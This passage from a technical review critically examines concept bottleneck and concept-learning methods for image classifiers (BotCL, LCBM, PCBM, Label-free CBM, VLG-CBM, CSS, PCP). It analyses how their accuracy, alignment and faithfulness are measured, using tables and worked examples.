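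For the ablation, Wang and colleagues varied the weight of one term at a time. On the birds and ImageNet they measured only accuracy, because nobody knows the right concepts for those images. On the artificial images, where the five relevant shapes are known, they also measured concept quality. They matched each shape to one concept and calculated completeness (how reliably the concept covers its shape), purity (whether it covers only that shape) and distinctiveness (how much the concepts differ in what they cover).

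Raising the weight of the contrastive loss almost always improved accuracy, with large gains on the birds and the artificial shapes. The consistency and distinctness losses hardly affected accuracy on photographs, apart from a slight drop on the birds when their weight was zero. On the artificial shapes, they changed the quality measures as intended, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Someone tuning BotCL for accuracy would therefore have almost no reason to keep these two losses. Large weights for them made training fail.

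L_binary should make the scores easier to read, but giving it a higher weight lowered both accuracy and the quality measures. Wang and colleagues explain that the scores also encode other information, such as the area a concept occupies, and that making them binary removes this information. The quality measures depend on where a concept appears, so they do not reflect that a score for "wing" is harder to interpret if it also depends on the wing's size.

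The comparison with simpler methods separates accuracy from quality even more clearly. These are the results with 15 concepts, where k-means and principal component analysis (PCA) find concepts in the activations without regard to the classes:

| Method | Completeness | Purity | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.432 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 64.5% |
| k-means | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.272 | 74.7% |
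| BotCL | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.452 | 99.8% |

A k-means concept nearly always covers a single shape, while BotCL's concepts often cover several, but a classifier built on the k-means concepts is much less accurate than BotCL. With only five concepts, BotCL's purity falls to 0.453 and its accuracy to 83.5%. Too many concepts also make training fail, so users must tune the number for each dataset.

### Removing a stroke from a 9

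The best-known illustration of BotCL uses the reconstruction version with 20 concepts on MNIST. Among the five most frequently active concepts, a 9 and a 0 share three and differ only in concept 2, whose attention lies at the lower end of the 9's vertical stroke. In simplified form, the scores are:

| Image | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concepts 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
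| 9 with concept 2 removed | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

When Wang and colleagues set concept 2 to zero, the decoder produced something like a 0 from the changed scores. Concept 1 seems to represent the absence of a circle in a 7, because setting it to zero made a circle appear at the top of the reconstructed digit, which then looked more like a 9.

If the other scores also match, the first result follows from the table. The decoder receives only the scores, so it has to draw the same picture when they are identical. The linear layer would also have to give the same class. But the experiment shows what the decoder has learned to draw for a set of scores, not what made concept 2 active. A concept that meant "9 and not 0" would produce the same drawing. Wang and colleagues report that concepts highlight the same pattern in different digits, which counts against so narrow a meaning. A more direct test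 would erase the lower stroke from the picture and check that the score for concept 2 falls while the others stay the same.

For photographs, which the decoder cannot redraw, the researchers retrieved the images with the most similar concept scores. For a yellow-headed blackbird, removing the concept for the yellow head returned more black-headed birds. Removing the concept for feet didn't change the top eight images, presumably because most birds in the collection have visible feet.

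### Asking people what the concepts show

Wang and colleagues also recruited 20 people per concept for MNIST and 30 for the birds. Participants looked at images with a concept's attention map and chose phrases from a fixed list to describe it, or "None of them" if they saw nothing consistent. For comparison, the researchers marked regions by hand and produced random scribbles.

| Data and regions | Found something consistent | Pairs with the same answer | Overlap between concepts |
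|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, by hand | 100% | 83.8% | 0.071 |
| MNIST, BotCL | 82.5% | 58.1% | 0.199 |
| MNIST, random | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0.438 |
| Birds, by hand | 94.9% | 59.5% | 0.512 |
| Birds, BotCL | 87.4% | 53.0% | 0.549 |
| Birds, random | 21.2% | 19.8% | 0.574 |

The last column measures how similar the answers for different concepts were, so lower is better. People recognized something in BotCL's regions and often agreed on what it was. They were less able to tell the bird concepts apart. The overlap of 0.549 for those concepts is closer to the value for random scribbles than to that for regions marked by hand.

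This is evidence of alignment, but only for the highlighted regions. A concept could highlight beaks whenever it is active and still miss half the beaks in the collection, and participants would not notice. The study also had no group for BotCL without the consistency and distinctness losses, so it does not show that these losses make the concepts easier to recognize.

### When predictive power counts as faithfulness

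An earlier method used a much weaker test. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) adds a concept layer to an ordinary classifier and trains the two together. "Ante-hoc" means that the model learns its explanations during training. The concepts form a side branch whose linear layer also predicts the class. A reconstruction loss encourages the concepts to keep the information needed to reconstruct the image, and a fidelity loss penalizes differences between the branch's prediction and the main classifier's.

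They call the branch's accuracy on the true classes "faithfulness", which differs from the meaning used here. Their "fidelity", the share of images on which the branch and the main classifier agree, is closer to it. Without concept labels, the results were:

| Data | Main classifier's accuracy | Concept branch's accuracy ("faithfulness") | Agreement ("fidelity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 90.9% | 99.1% |
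| ImageNet | 65.1% | 59.7% | 90.2% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 81.0% | 79.3% | 97.8% |
| Birds (CUB) | 63.1% | 61.5% | 97.5% |

For about one ImageNet picture in ten, the concepts therefore lead to a different class from the one the main classifier predicts. Even when the two agree, the main classifier's prediction doesn't pass through the concept layer. Sarkar and colleagues set the strongest concepts to zero and found that the branch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.2%, which they take as evidence that the concepts explain the decisions. However, this change would not have affected the main classifier's predictions.

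A high score on their "faithfulness" measure is also weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the model had ten concepts, most of which responded to a single class, such as cats or frogs. Ten concepts that repeated the class scores would be as predictive as the classifier, but they would explain as little as the perfect explanation in the SURF check.

Their ablation of the decoder supports the same point. Without the decoder and its reconstruction loss, the model was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, but judging from example pictures, the images that scored highest on each concept no longer had anything obvious in common. Sarkar and colleagues did measure the distance between learned and annotated concepts on two datasets with attribute labels. On the animal dataset, the distance was 0.99 for SENN, 0.97 for their model without concept labels and 0.89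 with them. Since full supervision reduced the distance by only 8%, the measure may not be very sensitive to meaning.

### LCBM and agreement with annotated concepts

In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) tested BotCL and their own Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) against concept labels the models had not used in training. One task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, with the ten digits as the annotated concepts. They found the best one-to-one match between learned and annotated concepts, then calculated an F1 score, which is 1 if a concept finds every example of its digit and nothing else. They also tested ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned examples, and Label-free CBM, which uses CLIP to score phrases.

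| Method | Accuracy, even or odd | F1 for the digits |
|---|---|---|
| BotCL, contrastive | 98.0% | 0.47 |
| Label-free CBM | 97.7% | 0.52 |
| ProtoPNet | 97.5% | 0.26 |
| LCBM | 97.3% | 0.88 |
| SENN | 96.1% | 0.61 |

The accuracies differ by less than two percentage points, while the F1 scores range from 0.26 to 0.88. This can happen because a concept that responds to every even digit is ideal for the classifier, but as a detector of 4s it is right only one time in five, which gives an F1 of 0.33. BotCL's linear layer uses the concept scores by construction, and 98% accuracy confirms that they carry the information the task requires, but neither fact shows that any concept means "4". Even meaningless projections of the data can classify well, as the Elements experiment in the next section shows.

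Agreement with labels does not guarantee accuracy either. On photographs of skin lesions, LCBM and Label-free CBM both had an F1 of 0.58, but LCBM's accuracy was 81.8% and Label-free CBM's was 46.0%.

Where a dataset had annotated concepts, De Santis and colleagues set BotCL to learn the same number, which a user without annotations could not do. This choice may also have put BotCL at a disadvantage. On the birds, it reached 51.1% accuracy with 112 concepts, compared with 74.0% with 50 concepts in the original BotCL paper. The ordinary classifier was also less accurate in the later study, at 68.0% instead of 73.1%, but this accounts for only a small part of the difference.

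Their user study had 72 participants, who answered nine questions about each method, divided among three tasks: finding the intruder among five images, choosing an image that completed a set, and naming a concept in one or two words. LCBM's largest advantage over BotCL on any dataset was 25% for finding intruders and 64% for completing sets, and people's names for its concepts were more alike. With so few questions, the study can have covered only a small share of the concepts.

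The researchers also flipped concept scores at random and measured how much accuracy fell. LCBM's accuracy dropped sharply on five of the seven datasets, but much less on the skin lesions and the even-or-odd task. Like deletion tests, such interventions show whether the model uses the scores but don't show what the scores mean.

Besides a yes-or-no score, LCBM gives each concept an embedding of 128 numbers, which a small network uses to set the concept's weight for each class in each image. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, the embedding of a "vehicle" concept also captures colour and size. The embeddings let the model reach high accuracy with few concepts, but they also allow leakage, so a user who reads that "vehicle" is present and adds 3 points to the score for "truck" cannot tell whether those points come from the object being a vehicle, its size or something else in the embedding.

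## Concept labels from other datasets and from vision-language models: the Elements experiment

BotCL and LCBM learn their concepts first, and people name them afterwards. Three other methods start from a list of concept names. They add a layer to a frozen, pretrained encoder to compute one score per concept, and a new head learns to predict the class from those scores. The methods differ in whether the image labels used to train the concept layer, such as "striped", come from people who annotated another dataset, from CLIP or from an object detector.

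### Three sources of labels

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, take concept labels from other datasets, often Broden. For each concept, their method (PCBM) learns a direction v as TCAV does, from 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. An image with activations a gets the score (a · v)/‖v‖² for that concept. A sparse linear head then predicts the class from the scores.

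Using eight concepts from a dermatology collection, such as "blue-whitish veil", PCBM ranked a malignant skin lesion above a benign one 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original network. General concepts worked less well. With 170 of them, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 70.1% to 52.0%.

If the encoder is CLIP's, PCBM can also use CLIP's text vector for a phrase as the concept's direction, which requires no labelled pictures. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 then rose to 60.0%, but the number of concepts rose too, from 170 to 527. A hybrid version reached 68.0% by adding a second path directly from the activations to the class scores, so the concept scores no longer fully determine its predictions.

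Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested whether people could use the concept names. They trained models on biased pictures, such as a set in which every photograph of a keyboard included a cat, and showed 30 machine-learning practitioners the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class. The participants removed those that seemed out of place. Accuracy for that class on unbiased pictures rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so people learned something useful about the model from the names of its leading concepts.

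Oikarinen and colleagues introduced the second method, Label-free CBM, in 2023. A language model proposes phrases, CLIP scores every training picture against every phrase, and a linear layer on the frozen encoder learns to reproduce the scores. Because these scores serve as surrogate labels, the encoder does not have to come from CLIP.

In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) object that the resulting concept scores often do not match the picture, and that some phrases, such as "loud music", describe nothing visible. Their method instead uses Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. A concept's label is 1 if the detector finds at least one box with enough confidence, and 0 otherwise. The method discards phrases that never produce a box.

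VLG-CBM can mislabel training pictures because it uses the detector to check each picture only for the phrases listed for that picture's class. Suppose "red bill" is listed for one bird species but not for another that also has a red bill. Every picture of the second species then gets the label 0 for "red bill". If the phrase is on no other list, only pictures of the first species can get the label 1, and the layer can predict the labels well by recognizing the species instead of the bill.

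### Why random concepts classify well

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested all three methods in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They call a concept layer "faithful" if it minimizes the expected error between its scores and the true concept labels on the task's own images. In this report's terms, that is alignment, which does not depend on how the head uses the scores.

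They first replaced the learned directions with random ones and trained only the head. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of a classifier without a concept layer. The methods with real concept names were only slightly more accurate than the same number of random directions.

As with the completeness test, a trained head can recover the activations from random scores, and it may need far fewer directions than there are activations. Suppose the d activations always lie in a subspace with only m dimensions, so that a = Uz for some m coordinates z. Let the K rows of P be random directions. The concept scores are then

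c = Pa = PUz.

If K is at least m, the matrix PU almost certainly has full column rank, so its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ recovers the coordinates as z = (PU)⁺c. If the original head computes the class scores Wa, a new head that computes

WU(PU)⁺c

gives exactly the same class scores for every image. This is a linear function of the concept scores, which an ordinary linear head can represent.

For example, suppose an encoder has three activations and the third is always the sum of the first two. The original head computes

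zebra = a₁ + 2a₂ and horse = a₃.

Take two arbitrary directions, (1, −1, 2) and (2, 1, −1), and call their scores c₁ and c₂. The head only has to learn

zebra = 2c₁ − 5c₂ and horse = c₁ − 2c₂.

An image with activations (1, 3, 4) has concept scores of 6 and 1. Both heads give it 7 for zebra and 4 for horse.

Real activations are more likely to lie near a curved surface than in a flat subspace. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem showing that the number of random directions needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. Undoing such a projection may require a non-linear head, so the exact result for linear heads does not carry over.

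Srivastava and colleagues prove a related result without assuming a subspace. For a class score with weights w and k random concepts, the expected squared error of the best linear head is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The bound falls steadily as k grows and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as activations.

They therefore propose comparing models only when each class uses few concepts. Their Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the head. With an average of five, the accuracies were:

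| Encoder and data | Random directions | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-18, birds (CUB) | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit greatly reduces the accuracy of random directions in most cases, but on the birds they still beat Label-free CBM by 15 percentage points. The head can use a different handful of the 512 random directions for each species, and some of them will separate that species from others by chance.

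A small NEC makes the explanation shown to a user more complete. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in a Label-free CBM trained without the limit, 49% of its predictions on the birds changed. The same cut changed 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions. But high accuracy at a small NEC is not evidence of alignment, because concepts that just repeated the class scores would also give high accuracy with one concept per class.

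### The Elements experiment

To measure alignment directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects such as red striped squares on a white background. Every object's colour, texture and shape are known, and a known rule assigns each object to one of 36 classes based on them. They trained a small convolutional encoder on pictures with several objects, froze it, and added concept layers for classifying pictures of single objects.

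The Elements experiment compared two heads on the same concept scores. The trained head learned from examples, as usual, while the oracle head applied the true rule from concepts to classes. If the "red" score responded to blue and the "blue" score to red, a trained head could swap the weights and still classify everything correctly, but the oracle head would classify red objects as blue.

PCBM learned its concepts from four kinds of pictures: single objects like those in the task, groups in which every object had the concept, groups in which at least one did, and abstract patterns from outside the domain. Label-free CBM used similarities from CLIP or DINOv3, another vision model. As a control, it also learned from the true labels with 25% of them flipped at random.

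| Method and source of labels | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, single objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PCBM, groups, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PCBM, groups, at least one with it | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| PCBM, out-of-domain patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Label-free CBM, 25% random flips | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
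| Label-free CBM, DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained head's accuracy is almost perfect in every row, so it can't be used to judge the concept layer. With the oracle head, accuracy ranges from perfect to barely above chance (about 0.03).

Concept accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers about individual concepts, gives a different ranking. The second PCBM has a concept accuracy of 0.70 but an oracle score of 0.99. Colour, texture and shape may have three, three and four values in some order, which would give 36 combinations. Every picture would then contain three of ten concepts, and answering "absent" every time would be right 70% of the time. A wrong threshold could explain the low accuracy. A layer that learned "red" from groups of red objects may score a single red object below the threshold for "present", yet still score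 red above blue. The oracle head evidently relies more on the order of the scores than on the yes-or-no answers.

Alignment in this experiment is also separate from leakage. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that a trained head used leaked information even when the concept layer had learned from the task's own images and made no errors.

### Covariate shift

PCBM's concept labels are correct, but they belong to different pictures. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failure to covariate shift, meaning that the pictures change while the definition of the concept stays the same. They adapt a bound from the theory of learning across domains:

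J_task ≤ J_aux + ½ d̂ + Ω + λ.

J_task and J_aux are the average absolute errors of the concept scores on the task's pictures and on the auxiliary pictures that supplied the labels. Ω allows for the limited number of samples, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single concept layer could achieve on both sets. The divergence d̂ measures how different the two sets of activations are. To estimate it, the researchers train a linear classifier to tell the sets apart and compute

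d̂ ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

from its error rate ε. If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d̂ is zero. If it is wrong 5% of the time, d̂ is 1.8, which adds 0.9 to the bound. Since the concept error itself lies between 0 and 1, a bound that large guarantees almost nothing.

The divergence may still help to rank datasets. Across pairs of the four Elements image sets, it correlated above 0.9 with the change in error from one set to the other. The pairs included each set matched with itself, where both numbers are close to zero, which makes a high correlation easier to get. For CUB and Broden the correlation was above 0.85, but two datasets give only four pairs. A practical advantage of the method is that nobody needs to label concepts in the task's pictures.

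A large divergence does not necessarily mean that the concepts fail, because the classifier can use any difference between the sets, including ones that do not affect the concept scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues also treat λ as negligible because "striped" means the same in both sets. But for λ to be negligible, one linear layer must also be able to detect stripes in both sets of activations, which depends on the encoder.

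### Systematic label errors

The other two methods label the task's own pictures, so they avoid covariate shift, but CLIP and the detector make mistakes. Let c*(x) be the true concept labels of image x, c̃(x) the surrogate labels and f(x) the activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the layer trained on surrogate labels is also optimal for the true ones if

E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) f(x)ᵀ] = 0.

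For a linear layer with a standard loss, the gradient is the average of (score − label) times the activations. Training on the surrogate labels c̃ ends when this average is zero. Replacing c̃ with c* adds the average of (c̃ − c*) times the activations to the gradient, so the layer remains optimal only if that average is also zero. This requires the surrogate labels to be right or their errors to be unrelated to the activations.

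Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labeller that reports a boat whenever it sees water. Suppose one activation is 1 for a boat and another is 1 for water, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear layer that minimizes squared error learns the following:

| Labels for "boat" | Average of error × boat | Average of error × water | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0 | 0 | boat |
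| "Boat" whenever there is water | −0.25 | 0.25 | water |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | −0.125 | 0 | 0.25 + 0.5 · boat |

The second labeller produces a detector that is named "boat" but detects water. Random label flips are much less harmful, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the oracle score of 0.98 to unsystematic errors cancelling out.

The last row shows that this explanation is not quite right. A flip turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, so the error is never positive for pictures with a boat and never negative for those without. The error is therefore related to the boat activation, and the condition fails. The layer still works because the flips only shrink the score towards 0.5. Pictures with a boat score 0.75 and those without score 0.25, so their order is unchanged and a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. The error does not damage the concept because it does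 not bring in another one, such as water.

### Two measures that disagree with the oracle

Schmalwasser and colleagues look for systematic errors by calculating the absolute correlation between the label errors for each concept and each of the encoder's activations. The average was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. The oracle scores give the opposite ranking, at 0.04 for Grounding DINO, 0.54 for CLIP and 0.78 for DINOv3.

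The averages are close together, but a more basic problem is that the measure can score uninformative labels the same as informative ones. For example, a detector that never finds red makes an error of −1 on red objects and 0 on the rest. A labeller that gives red objects 0.3 and all others 0.2 makes errors of −0.7 and 0.2. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a correlation, so both sets of errors have identical correlations with every activation. But a layer trained on the detector's labels learns nothing about red, while one trained on the labeller's can rank every red object above every other object. The measure may therefore penalize CLIP for the narrow range of its similarities.

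Averaging over activations also hides failures to detect concepts that few activations respond to. If two of 64 activations respond to red, a detector that never finds red could have an average correlation of only about 0.03. The researchers also consider the size of the errors, but the ranking uses just the correlations.

The oracle score may in turn exaggerate VLG-CBM's failure. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but rarely recognized several other concepts, so training would lower the scores for those concepts on every image. If "blue" ranges from −3 to 3 while "red" ranges from −7 to −5, an oracle that compares raw scores labels every red object blue, even if the "red" score always rises when red is present. It could label nearly everything a blue triangle, which would be right once in 36 times. VLG-CBM rescales each concept score before its own head uses it, and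 giving the oracle the same rescaled scores would show how much of the failure comes from scale. The concept accuracy of 0.85, the highest of the three, suggests that the layer had learned more than the oracle score of 0.04 implies.

The other puzzling measure is the cosine similarity that Schmalwasser and colleagues computed between each learned direction and a reference direction trained on the task's true labels. For PCBM the values seem reasonable, from 0.96 with single objects to 0.47 with out-of-domain patterns. For VLG-CBM and all versions of Label-free CBM, they are between 0.02 and 0.05. This includes the version with randomly flipped labels, which has a cosine of 0.02 even though its concepts are 98% accurate.

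Different directions can produce the same scores when the activations do not fill the whole space. In the earlier example, the third activation is the sum of the first two, so a = (z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂). The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1) both give the score z₁ for every image, but they are perpendicular, so their cosine is zero. PCBM probably looks better partly because its directions and the reference directions come from the same kind of training.

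Different training algorithms can also settle on different directions when a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly and nothing limits its weights, because no finite weights minimize the loss (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, *Probing the Probes*, 2025). So a low cosine is weak evidence that two concepts differ, although a high one is still good evidence that they agree. Comparing the concepts' scores on actual images would avoid this problem.

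### From shapes to photographs

Elements is an unusually hard test for the labellers. Grounding DINO was trained on natural images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its poor detection on Elements to the shift from such images to geometric shapes on white backgrounds. An oracle score of 0.04 on Elements therefore does not predict how well VLG-CBM's concepts match their names on photographs of birds.

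In other ways the test is easy. The PCBM trained on single objects had perfect concept accuracy, so a linear layer could extract every concept from the encoder's activations. The concepts also completely determined the class. With photographs, either condition may fail. If an encoder's activations contain little information about the colour of a bird's feet, even perfect labels cannot produce a good "red feet" score.

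The researchers repeated the error analysis on CUB, using human annotations for 50 concepts. Label errors from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all had statistically significant correlations with the encoder's activations. Systematic errors therefore also occur on photographs, but these correlations have the same limitations as those on Elements, and the experiment did not include an oracle head for CUB. The finding that a trained head can hide misaligned concepts carries over most securely, because it depends on algebra rather than on the images.

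### What a concept classifier learns from 50 examples

PCBM assumes that a linear classifier trained on pictures with and without a concept finds the concept's direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested such classifiers, known as probes, on 148 kinds of object in Broden, training each probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. The probes classified new pictures correctly 81% of the time on average.

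The researchers then collected pictures that the first probe had wrongly identified as containing the object. They trained a second probe with 50 of these mistakes as its positive examples. The second probe for "horse", for example, never saw a picture labelled as containing a horse. Probes trained this way still detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%. The average cosine similarity between the first and second probes was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together.

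The second probe's examples were selected using the first probe, which makes the two similar by design, so their cosine similarity is weaker evidence than the accuracy. Some mistakes may also have resembled the object itself, as a donkey resembles a horse, so the 74% may not come only from backgrounds. Still, the result shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without having learned the concept it is named after. Synthetic images that strongly activated the standard probe for "car" appeared to contain vegetation and stretches of road.

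In another test, the researchers replaced the background of each picture with a random one that did not contain the concept. The standard probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The accuracy of probes trained to match the outline of the object fell less, from 63% to 59%. Pasted backgrounds may also disturb the encoder in ways unrelated to the probe, which could explain why even these probes did so poorly.

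The standard probes did capture some information about their concepts. Moving the activations along the "dog" direction raised the predicted probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, and that of most other classes roughly half the time. The direction seems to represent dogs along with things that appear with them in the training pictures. A PCBM that learned "car" from street scenes could therefore pass a test on more street scenes but still give a high "car" score to an empty road.

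## Loss terms that hold a concept to its name: CSS, PCP and f-CBM

A trained head can classify well from concept scores that don't match their names, so the classification loss alone does little to make them match. CSS, PCP and f-CBM are bottleneck models that add loss terms to encourage this match, each using different outside information. CSS uses a small set of images that people have labelled with concepts. PCP uses only how often each concept occurs in each class. f-CBM penalizes concept scores that carry more information about the class than the concept labels do.

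### CSS and the colour of a bird's eye

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) begins by measuring how well CLIP's scores agree with expert annotations. On the CUB bird dataset, which has 312 annotated attributes such as "a red coloured breast", a linear head trained on CLIP's scores classified species with 75.8% accuracy, but concept accuracy was only 24.4%.

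CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to every part. For one red bird, CLIP's eight highest scores, all between 0.282 and 0.294, included those for a red breast, a red wing and a red eye. After CSS training, the same picture scored 0.685 for "a black coloured eye" and 0.624 for "a black coloured wing".

CSS (contrastive semi-supervised learning) keeps CLIP's score for each concept and adds a learned correction:

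c_k = v_image · v_k + w_k · ā.

Here v_k is CLIP's vector for phrase k, ā is the normalized average of the image encoder's patch activations, and w_k is a set of weights that training adjusts. A linear head predicts the class from the corrected scores. The loss has three terms:

L = L_contrastive + L_class + L_concept.

L_concept compares the scores with human labels and is zero for images without any. L_contrastive applies to every image. For two images i and j of the same class, it is

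−log [ e^(sim(c_i, c_j)/τ) / Σ_m e^(sim(c_i, c_m)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity of two images' concept scores, m runs over the other images in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss reacts. With τ = 0.1 and two birds of other species in the batch, the loss is 0.04 if the matching pair has a similarity of 0.9 and the other two have 0.5. It is 1.10 if all three similarities are 0.9. The term is meant to spread information from labelled birds to unlabelled ones of the same species.

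Training used nine concept labels per class for the birds, eight for RIVAL (everyday objects with 18 attributes) and ten for the AwA2 animals. A "label" seems to mean a fully annotated image, since nine amount to 30% of the training data for a bird species. If so, the 200 species required 1,800 annotated images and more than 560,000 individual attribute annotations, which is a lot for a method meant to reduce annotation.

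| Data | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, CSS | Class accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 24.4% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| Objects (RIVAL) | 58.9% | 77.5% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 49.0% | 81.1% | 90.1% | 93.2% |

The headline gain of 29.95 percentage points in concept accuracy is the mean over the three datasets, and the mean gain in class accuracy is 3.84 points. On the bird dataset alone, concept accuracy rises by 39.1 points and class accuracy by 5.6.

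Selvaraj and colleagues did not test CSS with any of its loss terms removed, so these results don't show which term produced the gain. The closest they came to an ablation was comparing CSS with LaBo, another CLIP-based bottleneck model, after fine-tuning LaBo's last layers on the same concept labels. The two models had similar class accuracy, and CSS had higher concept accuracy, especially with few labels. But CSS differs from LaBo in both its correction layer and its contrastive loss, so either could be responsible.

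The contrastive loss could also do harm because, like BotCL's, it rewards identical concept scores within a class, whether or not the same concepts are visible. With CSS, the standard deviation of the scores within a species fell from 0.19 to 0.08, which Selvaraj and colleagues count as an improvement. Comparing this spread with that of the human labels within a species would show whether the scores had become too uniform.

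The "intervention" in CSS fills gaps in the list of concepts rather than correcting concept scores. The model often confused California gulls with western gulls and common terns with Arctic terns, pairs whose expert labels are nearly identical. Selvaraj and colleagues added 128 phrases for these four species and retrained the head, which raised accuracy from 81.45% to 82.57%. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the usual test on birds, replacing CSS's concept scores with the true values, and its predictions got worse. But they probably used a weaker version of CSS, since with their ResNet-18 encoder it identified only 51.2% of the species.

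### PCP: learning concepts from their frequency in each class

In medicine, even nine annotated images per class may be hard to get. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2025) replaces concept labels with priors, the probabilities of each concept in each class. In PH2, a collection of 200 skin-lesion images, the prior for "atypical pigment network" is 0.97 among melanomas.

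For each training image, the Prior-guided Concept Predictor (PCP) draws a random 0 or 1 for each concept from the priors of the image's class, so about 97% of melanomas get a 1 for atypical pigment network. PCP uses this list to amplify some of the image's features and then predicts the probability of every concept. After training, PCP runs without the list, so the concept layer learns with a hint about the diagnosis that it won't have in use.

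The loss has four terms, here with the weights for the skin lesions:

L = L_triplet + L_match + 0.3 L_KL + 0.01 L_entropy.

The triplet term pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those from different classes apart. The matching term multiplies the predicted concepts by each class's priors, adds up the products and rewards predictions that give the correct class the highest total. The KL term compares a concept's average predicted probability within a class with its prior. The entropy term steers PCP's amplification toward a few concepts.

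None of these terms checks which images of a class have the concept. Suppose a concept has a prior of 0.6, and six of ten images from the class show it:

| Predicted probabilities | Average | KL term | Correct yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the six images with the concept, 0 for the rest | 0.6 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.6 for every image | 0.6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 for two images with it and four without, 0 for the rest | 0.6 | 0 | 2 |

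The triplet term tends to favour identical predictions for a whole class, as in the second row. A model can therefore achieve a low loss by recognizing the diagnosis and predicting the concepts that usually go with it. The priors also tie concepts to their names only weakly. If two concepts are equally common in every class, swapping their names leaves the loss unchanged. PH2 has two classes, so the priors distinguish each of its eight concepts from the others by only two frequencies.

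The network may still learn the right visual patterns if they are easier to find than the diagnosis, but the experiments don't show whether it does. On WBCatt, a collection of white blood cell images with 29 annotated concepts, PCP reached a concept accuracy of 90.2% and an F1 score of 79.0, compared with 95.3% and 88.8 for a model trained on the concept labels. The best F1 among four vision-language models was 41.4. None of the four had trained on these images, so a more revealing comparison would be a classifier that predicts the cell type and then gives that type's most common answer for each concept. For a concept with a prior of 0.97, that answer would be right 97% of the time without the classifier having to detect the concept. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues don't report this comparison, or a test of whether PCP's score separates melanomas with an atypical pigment network from those without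 one.

They did remove the KL and entropy terms:

| Terms kept | Blood cells, concept accuracy | Blood cells, F1 | Skin lesions, concept accuracy | Skin lesions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.6% | 66.7 | 71.3% | 52.7 |
| Entropy only | 81.6% | 57.7 | 70.4% | 47.2 |
| KL only | 89.2% | 77.0 | 72.4% | 65.4 |
| Both | 90.2% | 79.0 | 74.5% | 69.0 |

The KL term improves results in every comparison, but the entropy term worsens them unless the KL term is also present. Part of the KL term's benefit may come from correcting how often PCP predicts each concept overall. In melanomas, the predicted probability of an atypical pigment network was 0.00 without the KL term and 0.97 with it. If the prior is accurate, this change alone would raise accuracy for that concept in melanomas from 3% to 97%, even if PCP gave every melanoma the same score.

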